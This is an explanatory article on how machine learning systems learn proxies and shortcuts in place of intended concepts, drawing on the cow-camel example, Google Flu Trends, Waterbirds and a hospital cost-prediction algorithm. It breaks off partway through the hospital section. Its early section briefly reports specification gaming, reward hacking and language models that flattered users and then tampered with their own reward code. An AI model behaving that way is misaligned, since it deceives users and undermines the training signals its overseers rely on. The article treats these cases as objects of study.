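# When large datasets teach AI systems proxies instead of the intended concepts

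## What a proxy is, and what more data can and cannot change

Machine learning systems get their rules from examples. To build one that tells cows from camels, engineers collect photographs, label each with the animal's name, and run a program that adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its parameters, until the model's answers match the labels as often as possible. The engineers rely on the examples, rather than a written definition of a cow, to convey the *intended concept*, which is what they want the system to detect or pursue.

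Most photographs of cows contain grass and most photographs of camels contain sand, so a model can score well by telling grass from sand. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses this pair in a thought experiment in which the trained network fails on easy pictures of cows standing on a beach. Grass here is a *proxy*, something that occurs with the intended concept in the training data and that the system uses in its place. A decision rule based on a proxy is a *shortcut*. It works on data like the training data but fails when the proxy and the concept no longer occur together.

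In early twentieth-century Germany, a horse called Hans drew crowds by seeming to do arithmetic, but it was responding to cues that its trainer gave unintentionally. Researchers still speak of Clever Hans behaviour when a model gets the right answer for a reason that has little to do with the question. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, takes its name from the case.

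Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts. Engineers usually shuffle their examples, train on one part and test on the rest, so the cows in the test photographs stand on grass too. A *conflict test* exposes a shortcut by using items for which the proxy and the intended concept lead to different answers, such as cows on sand or camels on grass. A related measure, *worst-group accuracy*, is the accuracy on whichever subgroup the system handles worst, usually the one in which the proxy misleads. It can be far below the average. In the experiments of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), classifiers tuned for overall accuracy on data with strong misleading links fell below 10% on their worst group in several cases.

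### Wrong target or wrong feature

Proxies enter a system in two ways. Sometimes the designers choose a target that differs from what they want. For example, a hospital programme that should have found the sickest patients instead predicted what patients would cost. In other cases the target is right but the system predicts it from the wrong feature, as when chest X-ray models relied on recognising the hospital to make their predictions.

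The wrong-target error is easiest to see in systems that act, such as robots and game players. Researchers call it *specification gaming* when a system meets an objective as written without achieving its purpose. If the objective is a reward, a number that the training program gives for good behaviour, the usual term is *reward hacking*. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, so they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the track, and it circled over the same few blocks instead of finishing the race. Both systems learned to earn the reward, but the reward didn't match what the designers wanted. For language models,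 the reward often comes from a *grader*, an automated process that scores the model's outputs. A model is *reward-seeking* if it acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards, rather than on what users or developers want.

The wrong-feature error can occur even when every reward in training is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that moves through a simulated 3D world and has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training it shared the world with an expert bot that always took the right order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and was penalised repeatedly, even though its inputs included the penalties. It could still steer round obstacles well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar case,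 in which an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of the game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

Researchers draw the line between wrong-target and wrong-feature errors in different places. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups underspecified objectives, which several different goals would satisfy equally well on the training data, with wrong-feature errors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats underspecification as a common cause of wrong targets. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, which would make the coin's fixed position a design fault. Much of this disagreement is about words, and most cases can be settled by asking whether the designers would still be unhappy with a system that scored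 perfectly on every possible item, including the odd ones. If they would, the target is wrong. By this test the hospital had the wrong target, because even a perfect predictor of cost would fail it, while the coin was the right target, because everyone would have been pleased with a system that collected it perfectly.

The errors can also combine. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of language models that were rewarded in training for small cheats, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. Those models occasionally went on to tamper with the code that set their own reward.

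More data affects the two errors differently. If every label records cost, adding more of these labels won't make them measure illness. Better learning can even make the results of a wrong target worse, since, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed. More data seems able to fix only the wrong-feature error.

### The case for more data

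In 2009, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, three researchers at Google, made the classic argument for using more data in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They wrote mainly about language, which linguists had tried for decades to capture in rules. An informal, incomplete grammar of English ran to more than 1,700 pages. The successes had come in speech recognition and machine translation. These tasks are harder than sorting documents by topic, but people do them every day and leave huge records of input and correct output. Simple models trained on such records beat elaborate models trained on less data.

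Google had released word-sequence counts from a trillion words of unfiltered web text, full of misspellings and broken grammar. The text was a million times larger than the hand-annotated Brown Corpus, and Halevy and colleagues judged that its size outweighed its flaws, because a collection that large records even very rare uses of words. They also noted that a method can start to work well once it has enough data. A program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs did poorly with thousands of pictures to draw on but well with millions. They argued that people care about only a finite number of distinctions, so for many tasks "a billion or so examples" come close to covering everything that matters.

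There is a serious argument that proxies result from small datasets and should fade as the data grows. A thousand photographs may include no cows on beaches, but a billion will include many, along with camels in meadows and cows in car parks, and each of these contradicts the rule that grass means cow.

### Google Flu Trends

A month before that article came out, Google published what looked like a confirmation. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports each week what share of doctor visits are for flu-like illness, but the figures arrive one to two weeks late. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues set out to estimate them within a day from Google searches.

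Their method used no knowledge of influenza. They took weekly counts for the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and tested each query on its own as a predictor of the CDC's figures in each of nine regions, fitting 450 million models in all. The flu data they fitted these models to covered 128 weeks per region, or 1,152 data points. The procedure ranked the queries by fit and kept the top 45, which all had some connection with flu, but 19 of the next 55 had none. "High school basketball" was among the top hundred because its season coincides with flu season, and accuracy dropped steeply when the 81st query, "oscar nominations", was added. Over 42 later weeks not used in the fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

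Then a new strain of flu, H1N1, spread in 2009 outside the usual season, and the system missed it. Google's engineers revised the model that year. The revised version overestimated flu visits by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and in early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. Between August 2011 and September 2013, it was too high in 100 of 108 weeks. A simple projection from CDC figures that were three weeks old gave better estimates.

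The sheer number of queries was part of the cause. If only one unrelated query in a million tracked the flu figures closely, 50 million queries would supply 50 of them, more than the 45 used in the model. Requiring a fit in all nine regions lowers the odds of such coincidences, but it doesn't exclude queries that follow winter across the whole country, and winter was the proxy here. The 42 test weeks could not reveal this because they covered another ordinary flu year. The 2009 pandemic was in effect a conflict test, because flu spread outside its usual winter season.

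Changes to Google's search engine probably also contributed to the overestimates of 2011 to 2013. Google began to suggest additional searches in 2011 and to return possible diagnoses for symptoms in 2012, and both changes could increase flu-related queries without any increase in illness. Google had not published its 45 queries, so outsiders could only infer this effect. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that a sudden surge in such searches, for example after a drug recall, might cause a false alarm.

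The Google Flu Trends episode is weaker evidence against Halevy and colleagues than its fame suggests. The system had an enormous number of candidate predictors but only 1,152 examples (weeks with a known answer), while their article had in mind something closer to a billion. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, among the system's best-known critics, wrote in their 2014 paper *Twitter* that its problems were not inherent to work with big data in general. A fair test of the optimistic view needs a case with plentiful examples.

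### A worked example

In the cow and camel example, the two animals are equally common. Shape indicates the right animal 90% of the time, because some animals are far away or half hidden. Background does so 95% of the time in the training data. Among cows, and likewise among camels, the two cues err independently, so a cow on sand is just as likely as a cow on grass to have an unclear outline.

We can measure the strength of such evidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a feature is right. For shape this is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, and for background it is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. When the two features agree, the best predictor adds these numbers, and when they disagree, it goes with the larger. An animal with the outline of a cow, standing on sand, has 2.20 in favour of cow and 2.94 in favour of camel, so the predictor answers camel, at odds of 19 to 9. The best possible predictor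 on this data therefore follows the background whenever the features disagree, and when they agree, both give the same answer. In effect it classifies landscapes, which is the best strategy as long as the data stay the same.

| Rule | Background as in training | Background uninformative | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow background | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Follow shape | 90% | 90% | 90% |

On the subgroup of cows on sand the background rule is right 0% of the time, behind an average of 95%.

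Adding more data of the same kind does not change the rule. Among 10,000 photographs, the two features disagree in about 1,400, with background right in 950 of those and shape in 450. Among 10 million photographs, the counts are 950,000 and 450,000. Those 450,000 cases are the exceptions on which the optimistic view depends, but about twice as many cases still favor background. More data does make the score more precise. The standard error of the measured 95%, roughly the size of its chance error, falls from 0.22 percentage points with 10,000 test photographs to 0.007 with 10 million.

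Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a laboratory version of this example. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). *Fishr* (2021) explains that a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a rule based on shape is right 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and colour matches the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. Colour is right 85% of the time on average in training, which gives it a log-odds of 1.73, against 1.10 for shape. An ordinary network should therefore follow colour, and Arjovsky and colleagues found that it did, with an accuracy of 87.4% in training and 17.1% once the link reversed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) uses a still simpler version, with one bit for shape and one for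 colour, in which the ordinary predictor is wrong 90% of the time after the reversal.

The example holds fixed how accurately the model can classify by shape, which more data can improve in practice. A network that has seen a thousand cows may reach 80% accuracy from their outlines, and one that has seen a million may reach 98%, at which point shape predicts the answer better than background does, even in the original data. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, worked out when more data corrects reliance on a proxy. If the whole picture implies the same answer in training and in use, and only the mix of pictures differs, ordinary training arrives at the right rule given enough data. On a version of the coloured digits built that way, the error fell from about 47% with 1,000 training examples to about 8% with 60,000. But if the link between picture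 and answer itself changes, as it does in the worked example, ordinary training goes on using the proxy even with infinite data. On three versions of the coloured digits where that link changed, it did badly at every data size.

So Halevy and colleagues are right about the many problems in which the input determines the answer and the learner just needs more examples. A blurred outline on a patch of sand is not one of these problems, because the image doesn't determine what the object is.

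### Different data

Suppose the team instead adds an equal number of photographs in which the background is uninformative, such as animals in zoos and at shows. Background is now right 72.5% of the time across the combined collection, the average of 95% and 50%. Its log-odds drop to 0.97 while shape stays at 2.20, so the best predictor follows shape. Far fewer new photographs would have been enough. Shape becomes the stronger cue once uninformative photographs make up more than one ninth of the collection, or more than one eighteenth if the new photographs reverse the link between background and animal.

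The repair lowers accuracy on photographs like the original ones from 95% to 90%, because the model no longer uses a clue that worked on them. A team that looks only at its old test set will see the repair as a loss. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports the same tradeoff in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Its experiments kept the fine-tuning set the same size and replaced ordinary items, in steps, with items containing misleading associations. As the share of these items rose, two models with 11 and 7 billion parameters got better on *kinds* of misleading association that were absent from training, and worse on ordinary items.

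The repair can also fail if the model can tell which source a photograph came from. The model then does best by using background on photographs from the original source and shape on the others. This gives 92.5% accuracy on the combined collection, against 90% for shape alone, so ordinary training pushes the model towards it. The model will then still label a cow on a beach as a camel if the photograph resembles those from the original source.

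In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to identify which of three large, diverse web image collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp) a picture came from. It was correct on 84.7% of pictures not used in training, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. It is less certain what the network relied on. Differences in subject matter would reveal the source, and traces of how each team processed its files might do so too. Either would be enough for a model to use the source as a proxy. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) examines what this kind of test measures.

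Designers can also benefit from knowing where their data came from. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that if cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from another, the difference is a sign that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Pooling and shuffling the pictures hides that difference. The method described in *Invariant Risk Minimization* keeps the sources separate and looks for a representation of the pictures on which the same classifier is best in every source. Such a representation could use the animal's shape but not the background. However, the method needs sources that differ in how closely the proxy tracks the concept, and a record of which source each picture came from.

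### Features that never disagree

The training data in the worked example contained some exceptions. Suppose they contained none, so that every photograph showed either a cow's outline on grass or a camel's outline on sand. "Follow shape" and "follow background" would then give the same answer on every photograph. Both rules, and any mixture of them, would get the same score on a thousand photographs or a trillion. Only photographs on which the rules disagree can distinguish them, and a larger collection of this kind would still contain none.

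*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned positions. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: go by shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures implies that shape is the intended rule, though people take that for granted.

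Their general account groups decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new data from the same source. This is ordinary overfitting, and more data of the same kind cures it. A third group, called shortcuts, works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set. The intended rule works on all three kinds of data. A standard benchmark tests only the first two, so it cannot distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut.

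Something other than the data must then determine which rule a system learns. Researchers call this the *inductive bias*, which is everything in a learning system that makes some rules easier to reach than others. Geirhos and colleagues list its sources as the network's architecture, the training data, the measure of error and the procedure that adjusts the parameters. In their example of the stars and moons, a fully connected network took a shortcut that a convolutional network, which applies the same detector at every position in the image, could not have taken. Shah and colleagues add chance, such as the random values at which a network's parameters start.

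Inductive bias also complicates the worked example, which assumed the best possible predictor. According to the research that Jiang and colleagues review, real networks have a *simplicity bias*, meaning that they rely on features that are easy to extract even when a harder feature would predict better. A patch of green is easier to extract than the outline of a cow, so a network may keep relying on the background well after the outline has become the better guide. The one ninth of uninformative photographs is therefore best read as a lower bound.

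In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues concluded that shortcut opportunities were "by no means disappearing" as datasets grew by orders of magnitude, and that even large and varied datasets usually contained many. They relied on studies of much smaller systems than those built since. Their argument about features whose predictions never differ holds for datasets of any size. Experiments are needed to show whether very large datasets still contain such features, and whether they contain enough of them to matter.

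### Four things "scale" can mean

Claims that scale solves shortcuts, or fails to, often run several quantities together.

*Data size* is the number of training examples, whatever their source. In the worked example, it affected only the precision of the score.

*Data variety* is the extent to which the examples include cases where the proxy and the concept differ. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a small grid world that earned reward for apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had also experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on episodes of 200 steps, the length used in the test. Size and variety usually increase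 together, since a collection from the whole web is both larger and more mixed than one from a single archive, so much of the improvement attributed to size may come from variety.

Increasing *model size*, the number of adjustable parameters, does not necessarily stop a model from relying on a proxy. In the worked example, the ideal predictor already uses the background, so a model that comes closer to the ideal also comes closer to using the shortcut. A larger model may be better at recognising both shapes and sources, but only the improvement on shapes helps. Size also offers no protection when the examples fit more than one task. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3, each with exactly two unknowns whose values had to be requested. When then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns,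 Gopher responded, "What's 6?"

*Amount of training* is how long a model's parameters are adjusted. Jiang and colleagues report that networks often learn the misleading feature early, because it is simple, and the intended one later, which suggests that longer training might help. But they also cite work in which traces of the early feature remain, and in which late training reinforces it. Large models generally go through *pretraining* on a large general dataset, then *fine-tuning* on a smaller one for a particular task. A proxy can enter at either stage, and more pretraining is a different intervention from more fine-tuning.

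Performance sometimes gets worse as any of the four quantities grows. Researchers call this *inverse scaling* when the quantity is a model's size, data or computation.

A failure is *reduced* if results on a conflict test improve, and *hidden* if only the average improves. Suppose the team with the cows and camels collects ten times as many photographs from better-known farms and deserts, and the background now matches the animal 98% of the time. The average rises from 95% to 98%, but the model still labels every cow on a beach a camel. Anyone who saw only the average would report progress, and with fewer beach cows in the test set, users would take longer to discover the failure. Conflict tests are also limited, because someone must suspect the proxy before anyone can collect the items that contradict it.

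## Bird classifiers with a planted background proxy

Waterbirds is a real dataset with almost the same structure as the cows and camels of the worked example, and researchers have used it widely to study shortcuts in image classifiers. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it from bird photographs in which annotators had marked each bird's pixels. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background of either water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the birds of each kind on the matching background and 5% on the other.

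| Training images | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the 4,795 images. A classifier could get them all wrong and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on this data, it classified every training image correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

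Planting a proxy lets researchers change one thing at a time. In ordinary photographs, a gull in a forest may differ from a gull at sea in its pose, its distance from the camera and the light, and there are few such photographs to test on. With pasted birds, the team could put half of each kind on each background in the test set and so measure accuracy on the rare groups properly. Researchers can also adjust how strongly background is linked to bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained the same network on three versions of the data, in which background matched bird 50%, 95% and 100% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4% respectively. Waterbirds is less useful for studying how hard proxies are to discover, because everyone already knows what the planted proxy is.

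### Larger models and memorised exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, kept the training data fixed and increased model size. They used *reweighting*, which makes each group count equally in training, so that the 56 waterbirds on land count as much in total as the 3,498 landbirds on land. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network, randomly combined its outputs into between 1 and 10,000 new features, and trained only a linear classifier on those features. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, they widened a small neural network in steps. The task was to recognise blond hair, and the proxy was gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training portraits show blond men.

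Average error fell as the models grew, but worst-group error rose. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, came from a model with 90 features, which was too small to fit all the training images. The best model that fit them all had a worst-group error of 42.4%. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, and networks that fit all the training data had worst-group errors above 60%.

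The paper's explanation is based on memorisation, which here means fitting a training example through its incidental details, in a way that doesn't carry over to new images. A small model can't memorise much, so when reweighting makes errors on the 240 birds with the wrong background count more, it can do well in training only by using the bird. A large model can get a perfect training score either by using the background and memorising those 240 birds, or by using the bird and memorising every image in which the bird is hard to make out. Training tends to arrive at the solution with the smallest weights, and every memorised example adds to the weights, so it tends to favour the solution with fewer examples to memorise.

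The researchers tested this explanation on 3,000 artificial data points, 300 (10%) of which were exceptions to the proxy. The proxy was almost noiseless and the intended feature was noisy. A rule that used only the intended feature would get about 480 points (16%) wrong, while a rule that used only the proxy would get the 300 exceptions wrong. Relying on the proxy therefore required less memorisation, and large models' worst-group error levelled off at around 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When half the points were exceptions, relying on the proxy would have meant memorising 1,500 points, and the large models then had the lowest worst-group error. They also did best when the researchers replaced the proxy with noise.

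The same comparison appears in a proof for linear models. If *n* is the number of training examples and *m* the number of exceptions, the squared size of the weights needed to follow the proxy grows at most in proportion to *m*, while the squared size needed to follow the intended feature grows at least in proportion to *n*. When *m* is a small enough fraction of *n*, the model follows the proxy. Under the theorem's conditions, a large model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a small one can stay below a quarter. However, the theorem assumes that at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, compared with one in 20 in Waterbirds, so it supports the mechanism without predicting the measured errors.

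This also explains why discarding data helped. Once a model fits every training example, giving some examples more weight does not change which perfect solution has the smallest weights, so reweighting loses its effect. Sagawa and colleagues instead removed examples, which does change that solution. They cut every group to the size of the smallest, breaking the link between proxy and concept. This left 224 Waterbirds images, less than 5% of the total. The background now matched the bird only half the time, so a model relying on it would have had to memorise the other half of the images. On this reduced set, larger models had lower worst-group error as well as lower average error. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the best reweighted network trained on all of it, with about the same average error.

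In these experiments, increasing model size made worst-group error worse only when training used reweighting, a method meant to reduce that error. Without reweighting, worst-group error was about 44% on Waterbirds and over 50% on CelebA whatever the model's size. Average error meanwhile fell as low as 4.2% and 4.6%, so increasing model size hid the failure on the worst group. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also notes that the 2020 result concerns reweighted training. Even with reweighting, larger models seemed to do better on the worst Waterbirds group when training strongly penalized large weights, though not on CelebA.

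The effect of longer training also depends on the method. In the 2019 experiments, an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy rose from 6.7% after one pass through Waterbirds to 60.0% after 300. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst, a method called group DRO. The worst-group accuracy of those networks fell from 86.0% after one pass to 76.9% after 300.

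### What pretraining adds

Most Waterbirds experiments start from a network pretrained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) tested the effect of a larger pretraining dataset on vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on every other. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many photographs, reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds. The same architecture pretrained on ImageNet-1k reached only 44.6%.

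Those two networks also differed in how their makers altered the pretraining pictures, for instance by cropping or recolouring them. An extended study, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal and Li, 2023), added pairs of networks from other families. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for Swin, a family of transformers, and BiT, a family of convolutional networks.

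| Network | Parameters (millions) | Pretrained on ImageNet-1k | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny | 27.5 | 50.7% | 78.5% |
| Swin-Small | 48.8 | 62.5% | 83.2% |
| Swin-Base | 86.7 | 61.7% | 87.5% |
| BiT R50x1 | 23.5 | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| BiT R101x1 | 42.5 | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| BiT R50x3 | 211 | 60.3% | 80.5% |

More pretraining helped every network in the table. Larger networks did consistently better only after the larger pretraining. After the smaller pretraining, the largest network in each family did slightly worse than the middle one. All of these networks fitted the Waterbirds training images perfectly under ordinary training, so the 2020 finding that size makes no difference to an ordinary classifier's performance on its worst group appears to depend on pretraining.

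Accuracy still depended on the exceptions. When Ghosal and Li removed 90% of the waterbirds on land from the fine-tuning data, a BiT network's worst-group accuracy fell almost to chance, and a transformer's fell less steeply. When they cut the whole dataset from 4,795 images to 480 while keeping its proportions the same, one transformer's worst-group accuracy dropped from 82.5% to 60.6%. Dataset size alone therefore made a large difference, unlike in the worked example, probably because the bird in a Waterbirds picture determines the label.

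### A feature learned but underused

A classifier that fails on waterbirds in forests might never have learned what a waterbird looks like, or it might have learned this and given it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the two possibilities by pasting the test birds onto plain grey. The network trained with a 95% link scored 93.7% on its worst group, and the one trained with a 100% link, which had never seen an exception, scored 94%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%. The first two networks had therefore learned what the birds look like, but the background outweighed this information. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much like the log-odds in the worked example.

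The network's reliance on the background comes largely from its last layer. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them to produce the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the last layer with one fitted to a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background no longer helped on ordinary pictures.

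Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to compare training methods. Retraining raised an ordinary network's score on its worst Waterbirds group from 68.8% to 91.1%, while a group DRO network's score went from 90.6% to 90%. Group DRO had mostly improved the last layer, and its features were no better than those from ordinary training.

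Most of the networks' bird features came from pretraining on ImageNet rather than from Waterbirds. A network pretrained on ImageNet-1k reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group when the researchers retrained only its last layer and never trained its features on Waterbirds. A randomly initialized network, which learned its features from Waterbirds alone, reached 56%. ImageNet-21k includes many of the Waterbirds species among its categories. CelebA gives better evidence that a network can learn the intended feature from skewed data, because a randomly initialized network reached 86% there after last-layer retraining, compared with 88% for a pretrained one.

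Good features are also not enough if the last layer learns from skewed data. Ghosal and Li froze a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, trained a new last layer on the ordinary Waterbirds training set, and got a worst-group accuracy of 68.3%. Izmailov and colleagues reached 94% with a different frozen network and a balanced set. The balance of the data probably explains much of the gap, though the difference in networks may explain some of it.

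Last-layer retraining does not always recover the intended concept. Kirichenko and colleagues also built pictures with a handwritten digit (the proxy) in the top half and a car or truck (the intended concept) in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, the network misclassified every picture where the two did not match, and a new last layer could not fully recover the vehicle from the network's features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that, on medical data, the method can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves models susceptible to proxies. Like a conflict test, the method works only for a proxy that someone already suspects.

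### Why the background gets the larger weight

In Waterbirds, unlike in the worked example, the bird predicts the label better than the background does, because the bird determines the label. Networks still rely on the background, as their simplicity bias would suggest. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this by distinguishing a feature's *predictivity*, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

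To vary predictiveness and availability independently, the researchers generated data with two hidden features and made the proxy more available by multiplying its size in the input. The intended feature was right 90% of the time and the proxy at most that often. They then measured how much more a trained network relied on the proxy than the best possible classifier would. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the proxy, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias. Adding a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more of it on the same data.

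They also proved a version of the result for very wide two-layer networks, using several approximations. A linear network is not biased towards the more available feature. A network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear kind that outputs zero for negative inputs, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *aμ*. Here *a* is the feature's amplification and *μ* is the distance of its average value from the boundary between the classes, which is larger for more predictive features. The value of *μ* is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. By this formula, the less predictive feature dominates once its amplification is about 24% greater than the other's.

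On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues set the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. Networks responded to the background far more than the best possible classifier would have. When the researchers enlarged the bird, blanked out parts of the background or removed its colour, accuracy rose on pictures where the bird and background didn't match, even though none of these changes altered how often the two matched. Availability may also explain some of the benefit of pretraining, since a network that has already learned to recognise gulls can extract them more easily. However, the background effect also appeared in ImageNet-pretrained networks.

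### What stochastic gradient descent learns first

Networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly nudges every parameter in the direction that most reduces the error. Full gradient descent computes each nudge from all the training examples. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) uses a small random batch each time, which takes less computation but makes the nudges noisier.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved how shortcut learning unfolds in one case. Each input is a list of *d* values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, a rule called XOR (exclusive or). Neither value alone helps predict the label. The third value is the proxy, which equals the label except in a fraction *λ* of cases. A two-layer ReLU network could represent either the XOR rule or the proxy.

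SGD learns the proxy first because raising the weight on the third value reduces the error immediately, whereas the weights on the first two help only in combination. Early in training, the push towards the XOR rule is smaller than the push towards the proxy by a factor of about √*d*. The proxy's weight grows exponentially, and the network soon gets the ordinary examples right with large margins. These examples then contribute almost nothing to later updates, so the XOR rule stops developing. If exceptions are rare enough (*λ* must shrink faster than 1/log *d* as *d* grows), accuracy approaches 100% on the ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn XOR if the proxy were absent.

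The outcome changes when exceptions remain a fixed share of the data. In simulations with *d* = 100 and enough exceptions, the proxy's weight grew, overshot and then shrank. Some units then learned the XOR rule, and the network came to classify the exceptions correctly, although other units kept the proxy. A simplified calculation for a single unit gives the growth rate of the XOR feature as 2*λ*(1 − *λ*) ln((1 − *λ*)/*λ*). This rate is 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so the intended rule is learned more than four times more slowly when only 1% of examples are exceptions. Every training step in this model uses fresh examples, so longer training also means more data of the same kind. Training longer on more data can therefore teach the network the intended rule, provided the exceptions are not too rare.

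Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, seem at first to disagree. They found that models trained with SGD rely on shortcuts less than models trained with full gradient descent, especially when SGD uses small batches and large steps, and that full gradient descent may increase this reliance. They proved this for linear models and observed it in deep networks on several benchmarks.

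LaBonte and Muthukumar ask which of two features SGD learns first, while Mirzaie and colleagues ask which of two training procedures ends up relying less on a proxy. SGD can learn the proxy first and still rely on it less than full gradient descent would. LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR proof assumes small steps and batches large enough to average out most of the noise, which makes SGD behave much like full gradient descent, but the benefit that Mirzaie and colleagues describe grows with smaller batches and larger steps. Their proof covers only linear models, which cannot represent XOR, so it remains open whether noisier training would let a model learn the XOR rule when exceptions are very rare.

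## A hospital programme that predicted cost instead of illness

Labels can themselves be the problem, as they were in software that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. In Waterbirds, every label was correct, and the difficulty was getting networks to classify images by the bird.

Large US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Because these programmes are expensive, hospitals use commercial software to identify which patients should get a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used. They had its inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and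 the patients' later health records, a level of access that outsiders rarely get to a commercial product.

The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

### From benefit to need to cost

Ideally, a hospital would enrol the patients who would benefit most. This is hard to predict because it requires comparing how each patient would do with and without the programme. Health systems simplify the problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. Databases don't record need directly, so the manufacturer used future medical spending as a substitute. The software predicted each patient's total spending for the next year from one year of insurance claims data, which included age, sex, diagnoses,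 procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race.

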